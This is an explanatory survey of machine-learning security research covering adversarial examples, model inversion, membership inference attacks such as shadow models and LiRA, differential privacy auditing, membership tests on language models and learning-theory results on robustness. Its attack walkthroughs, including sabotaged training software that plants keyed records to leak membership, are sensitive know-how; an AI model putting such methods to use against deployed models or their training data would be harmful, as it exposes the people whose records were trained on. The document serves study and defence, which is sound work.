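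They then trained four more copies of the network under attack, each from a different random start, and measured how much an altered image changed the copies' average output. They divided this by the typical difference between real images with the two labels. A score near 1 means altering the dog image changed the other networks' output about as much as replacing it with a real cat would. A score near 0 means their output hardly changed, so the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

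| Limit on the change | Ordinary network: examples scoring below 0.1 | Adversarially trained network: examples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At 8/255, the usual perturbation limit in CIFAR-10 research, standard attacks on an ordinary network almost always changed features that other networks also used. Nakkiran found bugs at the same limit, but he had to design an attack to find them, so the two results are consistent.

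Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters that can change slightly without greatly increasing the loss. At 3/255 it reduced the share of low-scoring examples from 39.6% to 16.2%. But robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and the attacker could still alter the useful patterns with changes no larger than before. Removing many of the bugs left the network nearly as easy to attack, as the MIT team's reply to Nakkiran would predict.

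The results were less favourable to the MIT team's other experiment. A network trained on images built from robust features kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already questioned whether the fragile patterns are truly useful. Crawford and colleagues say that paper took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough, but they think the constructed images still contain fragile patterns, which the new network relearns.

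The score assumes that networks with different random starts learn the same patterns, so a useful pattern that only one network had found would count as a bug. The experiments also cover only two datasets of small images, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

### What depends on the purpose

Nakkiran's examples show that what researchers should measure depends on their purpose. To someone studying learning, an error that only one network makes is a different phenomenon from an error that many networks share. To a security engineer, whether the difference matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has to work from her own copy will get little from examples that carry over to another model 0.8% of the time, but one who has the model itself can use them as well as any others. Robust accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so neither the scientist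 nor the engineer can answer their question with it unless researchers also report how the attacker found the errors.

The right baseline also depends on whether the research is about learning or security. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Researchers studying learning would naturally compare the robust network with the same network after ordinary training and try to explain the lost accuracy. Security researchers also have to compare the attack with simpler ones. Someone who submits ordinary images until one is misclassified would need about 17 attempts on average against the ordinary network, but only 8 against the robust one. By Goodfellow's formula, the robust network is the better choice only if adversarially perturbed images make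 up more than 9.4% of inputs. A stronger attack than the one in the experiments would raise that threshold.

Gilmer and colleagues praised an older spam filter designed to recognise deliberately misspelled words, a trick spammers were using at the time. The filter still made mistakes, and nobody has built a perfect one since, but it was useful because it made a common attack less effective. A security problem like spam counts as solved when attacks are no longer worthwhile, though it can return when attackers find something new.

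Research on learning has a stricter standard. Even on the simplified problem, the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 20 percentage points less accurate under attack than on clean images. Closing that gap might not be enough. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would solve the problem within the norm limit and also work outside it, where researchers can't easily measure success. He called the outcome disappointing because the best methods trained directly on the measured quantity and failed under other kinds of changes to the input.

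### In defence of a toy problem

Goodfellow called the norm-bounded game the "drosophila" of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study, mainly to learn about genetics in general, because it is cheap and breeds quickly. The game has clear rules, a computer can score it, and defenders have found it very hard to win.

He thought people had misunderstood why the changes are small. The limit on their size is meant to keep the original label valid, so it should be as large as possible without making the label wrong, and it doesn't matter whether people notice the change. On this view, the fact that real attackers don't need invisible changes is not an objection, because the game was never a model of an attacker.

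The argument is convincing only if something learned from the game is useful elsewhere. Goodfellow could cite a method based on adversarial changes that had performed best in a comparison of ways to learn from mostly unlabelled data. The relabelling experiment is another example, since it used small changes to discover something about ordinary photographs. Methods for testing defences have carried over much more than the defences themselves, and researchers now use adaptive attacks on language models. Rando and colleagues took the slow progress on this well-defined problem as a warning about the harder ones that language models pose.

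Gilmer and colleagues suggested a test that could serve both purposes. Researchers would collect several families of changes that preserve an image's content, such as rotations, new backgrounds and added lines, then train a model on some families and test it on the others. A good result would suggest that the model had learned something more general than how to resist one attack. It would not guarantee safety against an intelligent attacker, because the attacker could search for the worst change in a family the researchers left out.

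## Privacy attacks on trained models

A privacy attack uses a trained model to learn about its training data, whereas an adversarial example makes a model fail on a new input. Model extraction is a separate attack that copies the model itself. Security and machine learning researchers have worked together more closely on privacy than on adversarial examples, partly because each group already understood part of the problem. The best-known attack exploits overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data, which machine learning researchers had long measured. The main defence is a training algorithm with a proven privacy guarantee, and security researchers want such proofs for any defence but rarely get them.

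It is also easier to tell whether a privacy attack has worked, because the labelling problem does not arise. Whoever trained the model knows whether a record was in the training data.

### Model inversion

One early attack concerned medical data. Matt Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. Suppose that an attacker knows a patient's age, weight and dose, but not the patient's genes. She can enter each possible gene variant into the model and see which one best explains the dose. As Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) describe the attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, she picks the variant $t$ that maximises

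$$\Pr[t]\cdot p\bigl(y-f(v,t)\bigr).$$

Here $\Pr[t]$ is how common the variant is, $v$ is what the attacker knows about the patient, $y$ is the true dose, and $p$ is the likelihood that the model $f$ makes an error of that size. Researchers call this attack model inversion. Fredrikson's group later used a version of it to reconstruct faces from a face recognition system.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argued that model inversion need not breach privacy. If a gene affects the dose a patient needs, any good model will reflect that, and only a useless model would prevent people from drawing conclusions about every patient, including those whose records the model's owner never had. When they tried inversion on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it produced unrecognisable images that at best vaguely resembled the average picture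 with a given label. They therefore asked the narrower question of what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

### The membership game

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can be damaging by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. Geneticists already knew of a similar problem, in which someone could detect one person's genome in a study's published statistics.

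Yeom and colleagues defined the attack as a game, as cryptographers do:

1. The trainer draws a dataset from some population and trains a model on it.
2. She tosses a coin. On heads she picks a record from the training data, and on tails she draws a fresh one from the same population.
3. The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses which it was.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that she wrongly calls members. Her advantage is $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Members and non-members must come from the same population, since otherwise she could tell them apart without using the model.

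### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues presented the first well-known attack of this kind on machine learning models, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. The attacker in their experiments sees only the model's outputs, which are a probability for each label. She has no examples of how this model treats members and non-members, so she makes some:

1. Collect records that resemble the target's training data.
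2. Train several "shadow models" on parts of this collection, if possible with the same software or online service that produced the target.
3. Query each shadow model with records from its own training set and with records it has never seen, and mark its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give its output to the classifier.

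Shokri's team attacked models that they had trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon, which did not disclose the type of model. In one task, the model sorted 10,000 customers into shopping styles according to which of 600 products they had bought. Half of the records used to test the attack were members, meaning that the model had been trained on them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Precision is the share of records the attack labeled as members that really were members.

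| Model trained by Google | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data, 2 labels | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping styles, 2 labels | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping styles, 10 labels | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping styles, 50 labels | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping styles, 100 labels | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital procedures, 100 labels | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

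The attack did little better than guessing when the model was about as accurate on new records as on those it was trained on. But overfitting was not the only cause of leakage. When the task was to sort shoppers into 100 shopping styles, one of the Amazon models overfitted more than Google's but leaked less.

The attack also worked without real data. The team started from random records and kept changing them until the Google model labeled them with enough confidence, which took 156 queries per record on average. With shadow models trained on these synthetic records, the attack reached almost 90% precision but now found only about half of the members.

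Hiding the model's probabilities gave limited protection. Against a neural network trained on the shopping data, the attack was right 92% of the time, even when the network reported only its three most likely labels. Its accuracy fell to 66% when the network reported a single label with no probability. The security paper recommended regularisation, which worked better. Machine learning courses already taught this technique, which reduces overfitting by penalising large parameters. At a moderate strength, it lowered the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the network's own test accuracy from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty lowered the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but reduced test accuracy to 63%.

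### Overfitting and the attacker's advantage

A short calculation accounts for the 66%. Suppose the attacker says "member" whenever the model labels a record correctly. Her true positive rate is then the model's training accuracy, and her false positive rate is its test accuracy. If the network had learned its training records perfectly, these rates would be 100% and 66%, and she would be right $(1+0.34)/2=67\%$ of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members.

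Yeom and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let the model's loss on any record lie between 0 and $B$, and let the attacker say "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by $B$. Her advantage is then

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{loss on new records}]-\mathbb E[\text{loss on training records}]}{B}.$$

A large generalisation error, a standard quantity in learning theory, guarantees that a membership inference attack exists. The attack used in the experiments compares a record's loss with the average training loss. It needs one query and no shadow models. Its precision on CIFAR-10 was 69%, compared with 72–74% for the attack by Shokri's team. On CIFAR-100 its precision was 87%, compared with over 99% for the Shokri attack.

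A model can also leak information about its training data without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues imagined malicious training software that adds three artificial records for every real one, using secret keys to derive random-looking inputs and labels from the real record. An attacker who has the keys can repeat the computation for any record and check whether the model gives all three labels. With ten possible labels, a record outside the training set would pass by chance about once in a thousand tries. On sufficiently large networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9, even for a digit classifier whose training and test accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. The added records reduced accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.7 points, so the models' owners might not notice. The idea comes from earlier cryptography research on sabotaged encryption software.

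### A security standard for a learning problem

For several years, researchers mostly judged these attacks by their average accuracy or by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that an average is the wrong measure of privacy risk. They compared a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest with another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

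The problem also appeared in a real attack, which labelled a record a member of the training set when the model's loss on it was low. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They took this standard from computer security, where a detector that raises too many false alarms is useless however many attacks it catches.

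They also designed a stronger attack. A model's confidence in an easy picture reveals little, because it would have been confident anyway. An odd picture is more informative. Suppose that models that have never seen it typically give the correct label a probability of 10%, while models trained on it give 95%. If the target gives 95%, the picture was probably in its training data. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) makes this comparison for each record:

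1. Train many shadow models, half of them on data that include the record.
2. Convert the probability $p$ that each model gives the correct label into $\phi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. Compute $\phi$ for the target and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio means "member".

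The new standard changed the ranking of older attacks. One by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about unusual records, had seemed the weakest:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
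| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-10. This figure is rough, because 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is a quarter of one image, and even ten runs produce very few false positives. But it shows why low false positive rates matter. Suppose an attacker checks a million people, of whom 1,000 are in the data. An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% would correctly name 600 members and wrongly name 399,600 other people. LiRA, at the rates above, would name 22 members and 10 other people.

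LiRA needs a lot of computation. Carlini's team used 256 shadow models, each of which took about six minutes to train, so training them one after another would take roughly a day. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that many researchers still regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false positive rates when the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

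The stricter measure also complicated the earlier view that good training protects privacy. Carlini and colleagues found that two classifiers with the same gap between training and test accuracy could differ 100-fold in vulnerability. More accurate models also tended to leak more. The images most at risk were those unlike the rest of the data, such as mislabeled ones. Overfitting still matters if researchers measure it by loss, which also reflects the model's confidence. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success, so a company can use it as a warning sign without running the attack.

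Defending a model against adversarial examples can reduce the privacy of its training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) applied membership inference attacks to robust models and found that robust training could make the attacks more successful.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence an algorithm's output. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

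$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta.$$

When $M$ is a training algorithm, its output is the trained model. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, adding somebody's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. The constant $\delta$ allows for a small chance that this limit fails, and should be less than one divided by the number of records. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the limit on changes to an image.)

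The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $d$ contain the record and $d'$ not, and let $S$ be the set of models that would make the attacker say "member". The probability on the left is then her true positive rate, and the one on the right is her false positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0.00001$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most $2.718\times0.001+0.00001$, or about 0.27%, of the members. With $\varepsilon=8$, the same calculation gives 298%, which places no limit on the attacker. The result falls below 100% only at false positive rates below about 0.034%.

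The limit that differential privacy sets holds for every attack, including future ones, and for attackers with any amount of background knowledge. Empirical tests of robustness to adversarial examples cannot give this kind of guarantee, although researchers later derived robustness certificates from differential privacy. Differential privacy protects only what is specific to one record. A differentially private model can still reveal that a gene affects warfarin doses, and Shokri and colleagues thought a useful model had to reveal such relationships.

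### Private gradient descent

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made the guarantee practical for neural networks. They assumed a strong attacker, who knows the training method, has the finished model's parameters, and may even control all the other training records. Their algorithm changes ordinary training in two places, by clipping gradients and by adding noise:

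1. Choose a random group of training examples, about $L$ of them.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss for each example separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by $L$.
5. Adjust the parameters using the result, and record how much privacy the step has cost.

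As a formula, the gradient that the algorithm uses is

$$\tilde g=\frac1L\left(\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

In one experiment on handwritten digits, the clipping bound $C$ and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ were both 4, and the batch size $L$ was 600. A gradient of length 10 shrinks to 4 and one of length 3 stays the same, so no single image can change the sum by more than 4. Noise with a standard deviation of 16 in each coordinate hides a change of that size. Dividing the sum by 600 reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.027, while the pattern that many images share remains in the average.

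Each step leaks a little, and training takes thousands of steps, so someone has to keep track of the total. For an output $o$, the privacy loss is

$$c(o)=\ln\frac{\Pr[M(d)=o]}{\Pr[M(d')=o]}.$$

Earlier methods combined general bounds on this loss and greatly overestimated the total. Abadi and colleagues tracked $\alpha(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb E[e^{\lambda c}]$ for a range of values of $\lambda$. Upper bounds on $\alpha$ for the individual steps simply add up, and at the end the algorithm is private for any $\varepsilon$ with

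$$\delta=\min_\lambda\, e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

In one example with 10,000 steps, this reduced the provable $\varepsilon$ from 9.34 to 1.26 without changing the training. After 40,000 steps it was 2.55, so four times as many steps only about doubled the bound on privacy loss.

The table shows the accuracy they reached at $\delta=10^{-5}$. The last two columns apply the limit on membership inference.

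| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.3% | About 80% | No limit | No limit |
| 8 | 97% | 73% | No limit | 3.0% |
| 4 | – | 70% | 5.5% | 0.056% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 0.74% | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 90% | – | 0.17% | 0.003% |

Private training reduced accuracy slightly on digits but much more on photographs. The CIFAR-10 figures also make the method look better than it was, because Abadi and colleagues took the network's first layers from a model trained on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public data, and because the best networks of the time reached about 96.5% without privacy.

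An $\varepsilon$ of 8 may protect people better than its proof guarantees. Carlini and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training with guarantees too weak to be meaningful could still stop LiRA. But this evidence covers only one attack, and relying on it gives up the main advantage of a proof, which is that it also covers attacks no one has tested.

Six of the seven people who wrote the paper worked at Google, and the seventh, Goodfellow, did his work on it there before moving to OpenAI. Martín Abadi was known for work on security protocols and Ilya Mironov for cryptography, while Brendan McMahan and Goodfellow were machine learning researchers. They published it at a security conference, ACM CCS.

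### PATE

Abadi, Goodfellow and Kunal Talwar then joined Papernot and Úlfar Erlingsson on a second method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which they presented at ICLR 2017, a machine learning conference. PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label of a public image, and PATE adds random noise to the vote counts before selecting the winning label. A "student" model learns from these labels without access to the private data.

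The proof depends on splitting the data so that each record belongs to only one teacher, which means changing a record can change at most one vote. If 200 of 250 teachers vote "cat", changing one vote will almost never affect the result, even after noise is added. PATE works with any kind of teacher because it doesn't change how they are trained, whereas private gradient descent has to change every training step. But PATE needs unlabelled public data that resemble the private data, and enough private data to train many teachers.

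The same researchers could therefore publish similar work in either community. Attack papers also appeared in both. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) lists papers from 2019 at three security conferences (NDSS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and ACM CCS) and at ICML, a machine learning conference.

Privacy defences without proofs have fared much like defences against adversarial images. Carlini and colleagues note that many of these privacy defences later failed against stronger attacks. One that failed was InstaHide, which mixed and disguised training images.

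### Using attacks to audit a guarantee

A proof protects nobody if the proof is wrong or the code doesn't match it. Attacks can expose this, because the limit on membership inference also works in reverse:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 27.6% of the training set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring sampling error, a training algorithm that allows this must have an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 276\approx5.6$. If its designers had claimed $\varepsilon=2$, the claim would be false, because $\varepsilon=2$ allows a true positive rate of at most 0.74% at that false positive rate.

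Auditors can make the test harder by planting unusual records in the training data, because the privacy guarantee has to hold for every record. Milad Nasr, Papernot, Carlini and others published lower bounds of this kind for private training at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. A year later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others audited a published implementation and found that it did not provide the claimed level of privacy.

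A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. It gives a low value for $\varepsilon$, but a better attack could raise that value, just as a better attack can lower a defence's robust accuracy. Many companies nevertheless assess their models by attacking them. Carlini and colleagues called membership inference by far the most common method of auditing a model, because it doesn't require changes to the training. Companies that use a weak attack will underestimate the risk.

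### Do the tests work on language models?

The membership inference game depends on the trainer choosing at random which records go into the training data. Researchers who study a commercial language model usually cannot choose its training data, and often don't know what was in it. In 2023 two groups sorted text by date instead. They labeled text from popular sources that the model had probably trained on as "members", and newer text from after its training had ended as "non-members". Their papers, at ICLR and USENIX Security, reported AUCs of up to 0.8. Many others copied the approach, and at least ten new attacks on language models appeared in 2024. By then researchers wanted to use the attacks not only to study privacy but also to detect copyrighted books in training data and find out whether a model had seen benchmark questions in advance.

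Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, showed that these tests could not support the conclusions drawn from them. They trained a simple classifier to separate the supposed members from the non-members using only the words in each text. The classifier never queried the language model, so it could not measure what the model had memorised, yet it often did better than the published attacks on six datasets that more than ten papers had used. When the non-members are newer than the members, they mention newer people and events, and an attack can exploit that difference without detecting membership. The flawed datasets included data from a USENIX Security paper that Meeus had co-written, which helped to start the practice of testing attacks this way.

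The result means that we can't tell from the published scores how much of an attack's success comes from memorisation. It doesn't rule out memorisation by language models, since a difference in dates cannot explain the training text that ChatGPT reproduced in the repeated-word attack.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Duan and colleagues, had already warned about accidental differences between the two groups. It gave two possible reasons why attacks do poorly in fairer tests. One is that a language model is often trained on each text only once, among a vast number of others, so the text leaves little trace. The other is that membership itself is unclear. If a news story is missing from the training data but fifty sites that quote it are included, it is hard to say whether the story counts as training data.

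Meeus and colleagues suggested four better tests:

- Use the random split between training and test data that some open models come with. Few models have one, and removing duplicates afterwards can make the two groups differ again.
- Insert random, unique sequences into the data before training.
- Fine-tune an existing model on a small, randomly chosen dataset. The result may not carry over to the original training, where each text has less influence.
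- Keep the texts chosen by date, but correct for the difference statistically, for example by comparing only texts from just before and just after the cut-off.

Later work has addressed whether the attacks or the tests were at fault. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters, along with the shadow models that LiRA needs. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Membership is therefore somewhat detectable, but less easily than the earlier scores suggested. New attacks continue to appear, including *G-Drift MIA* (2026), which checks for changes in a model's internal features. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) is meant for auditors whose datasets differ and who lack the resources to train shadow models.

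The dispute matters most to a writer who wants to prove in court that a company trained a model on her book. A 2025 SaTML position paper argued that membership inference cannot provide such proof. She would need to know how often the test wrongly flags a model that was not trained on the book, and measuring that would require copies of the company's model trained without it.

Random sequences avoid this problem. Before publishing the book, its author could generate 1,000 random strings, print one chosen at random and keep the other 999 secret. If a model was not trained on the printed string, the chance that it assigns that string a higher probability than all the others is one in a thousand, whatever the model and its other training data. The method can't help with books already in print, and a single string in a huge collection may affect the model too little to be detected.

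## Learning theory: is robustness possible, and at what cost?

An attack can show only that one model fails. Learning theorists try to prove broader claims, such as that every model would fail, or that training a better one would take more data or computing time than anyone has. To do this, they needed an exact definition of what a robust model has to achieve.

### Robust risk

The ordinary risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a new example $(x,y)$. For the robust risk, an attacker may first replace $x$ with any input from a set $\mathcal U(x)$:

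$$R_{\mathcal U}(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y]\Bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is 1 if the classifier mislabels any permitted input and 0 otherwise. Suppose $h$ labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, but the attacker can make it mislabel 300 of those 950 by altering them within the permitted limits. The ordinary risk is then about 5% and the robust risk about 35%.

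The set $\mathcal U(x)$ can contain all images within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, all rotations of a picture, or all working variants of a PDF file. The formula assumes, as a norm limit does, that these changes never alter the correct label.

An error on an image that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to a model's ordinary risk. But the error counts in full toward robust risk if an attacker can reach that image from a typical one, so a model can have an ordinary risk near zero and a robust risk near 100%.

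Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, worked with a list of five:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but no program can compute its answers in a reasonable time.
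3. A fast one exists, but learning it takes far more data than ordinary learning.
4. There is enough data, but training would take too much computation.
5. None of these obstacles applies, and researchers just haven't found the right algorithm.

Theorists have constructed artificial tasks for each of the first four explanations. For the first, Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth function turns random numbers into images, and proved that small changes to those numbers can fool any classifier. The main evidence against this explanation for photographs is that people recognise objects well and small changes rarely fool them. Bubeck and colleagues suggested that a function producing real images may not be smooth enough for the theorem to matter.

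### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example $x$ has $d$ inputs and equals $y\theta$ plus random noise, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$. The noise in each input has standard deviation $\sigma$, which may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. They proved that a linear classifier with weights $w=yx$, computed from a single example $(x,y)$, is wrong at most 1% of the time.

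Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma=5$. On new examples the score in favour of the correct label averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so mistakes are extremely rare. An attacker who can change each coordinate of an input by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, because most of each weight is noise from the single training example. The score therefore drops by about 20,300, and the classifier mislabels nearly every example. If the learner averages ten training examples, much of the noise cancels. The drop is then about 7,500, and the error rate under attack falls below 1%.

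For this averaging rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. No other rule can do much better. If the learner has at most

$$n\le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples, where $c$ is a constant, then its expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, which is practically a coin toss. The proof looks at the best estimate of $\theta$ that anyone could make from the training examples. When there are few examples, every entry of this estimate is smaller than epsilon. The attacker can therefore subtract it from examples labelled $+1$ and add it to those labelled $-1$. Given everything the learner has seen, the two groups then look exactly alike. More computing power would not help, and the same change works against every learning algorithm, much as real adversarial images often fool several networks.

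The result depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every input value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, and then one example is enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step to a digit classifier greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

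Photographs don't closely resemble either task. Pictures of cats, for example, don't scatter evenly around an average picture. The experiments are better evidence that data matter for real images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network could correctly classify almost all of its training images even under attack, but only 47% of test images. On a dataset of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, trained on 300 million synthetic images, fits this pattern. But it is also very large, and according to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, theory suggests that robust models need more parameters as well as more data.

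Bubeck and colleagues proved that the extra data need not be enormous. They assumed that a robust classifier exists and that the data come from a family of distributions that is not too large, such as those a smooth neural network could generate. An algorithm with unlimited time can then find a robust classifier from relatively few examples. In Schmidt's task, a number proportional to $d$ is enough. But the algorithm may have to try exponentially many classifiers.

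### A predictor outside the class

Learning theory usually starts from a class of candidate predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. In a plane, straight lines can split three points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. No set of four points can be split in every way, so the VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is three. If the VC dimension is finite, ordinary learning works for any data distribution. The learner only has to collect enough examples and pick the predictor in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

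Adversarial training does the same with robust risk, picking the network that does best on attacked training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this can fail even when the VC dimension is 1 and the number of examples is unlimited.

A small version of the proof uses 300 images that lie far apart and all have the correct label $+1$. Every predictor in the class labels all 300 correctly, but exactly 100 of them have a weak spot, a point the predictor labels $-1$, within the attacker's reach. The class has one predictor for each choice of 100. The data come from only 200 of the images, so the predictor whose weak spots lie near the other 100 is perfectly robust on the data. An algorithm trained on 100 of these 200 images can choose a predictor from the class with no weak spots near its training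 images. But that predictor's 100 weak spots must then lie near the 200 images outside the training set, and the algorithm has no information about which 100 of those occur in the data. On average, 50 weak spots fall near images that do, so the average robust risk is $50/200=25\%$. The same argument works for larger numbers, and Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such cases into a single class for which no number of examples is enough.

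A predictor that answers $+1$ everywhere would have been robust, but it isn't in the class. Theorists call a learning rule improper if it may choose a predictor from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper rule learns robustly whenever the VC dimension is finite, whatever changes the attacker may make. Their rule trains many predictors on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, so that the others can outvote a predictor where it fails. The bound on the number of examples grows roughly with the square of the VC dimension for linear classifiers, and exponentially with the VC dimension for some other classes.

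These theorems assume nothing about the data distribution, so they apply to photographs too. But the class in the first theorem is contrived, and nobody has shown that the weak spots of real networks are arranged this way. The voting rule is impractical because it requires a perfectly robust predictor for each subset and a way to handle a possibly infinite set of attacks.

### Too much computation

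Bubeck and colleagues thought computation was the more likely obstacle. They studied the statistical query model, in which an algorithm queries averages over the data and receives slightly inaccurate answers. The model covers most standard training methods, including gradient descent, because a gradient is an average over examples. They constructed a task with $d$ inputs that an ordinary linear classifier can learn quickly. With unlimited time, a learner could use a moderate number of examples to find a classifier that withstands large changes to the inputs. But an algorithm limited to statistical queries would need a number of them exponential in $d$ to find one that withstands even small changes.

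The task hides two well-separated patterns in a few randomly chosen directions among many directions of pure noise. Anyone who knows these directions can tell the patterns apart robustly. An algorithm that uses only averages has great difficulty finding the directions, because many of the patterns' statistics match those of ordinary noise. The theorem doesn't cover learning methods that don't rely on averages, although the team believed the task was hard for those too.

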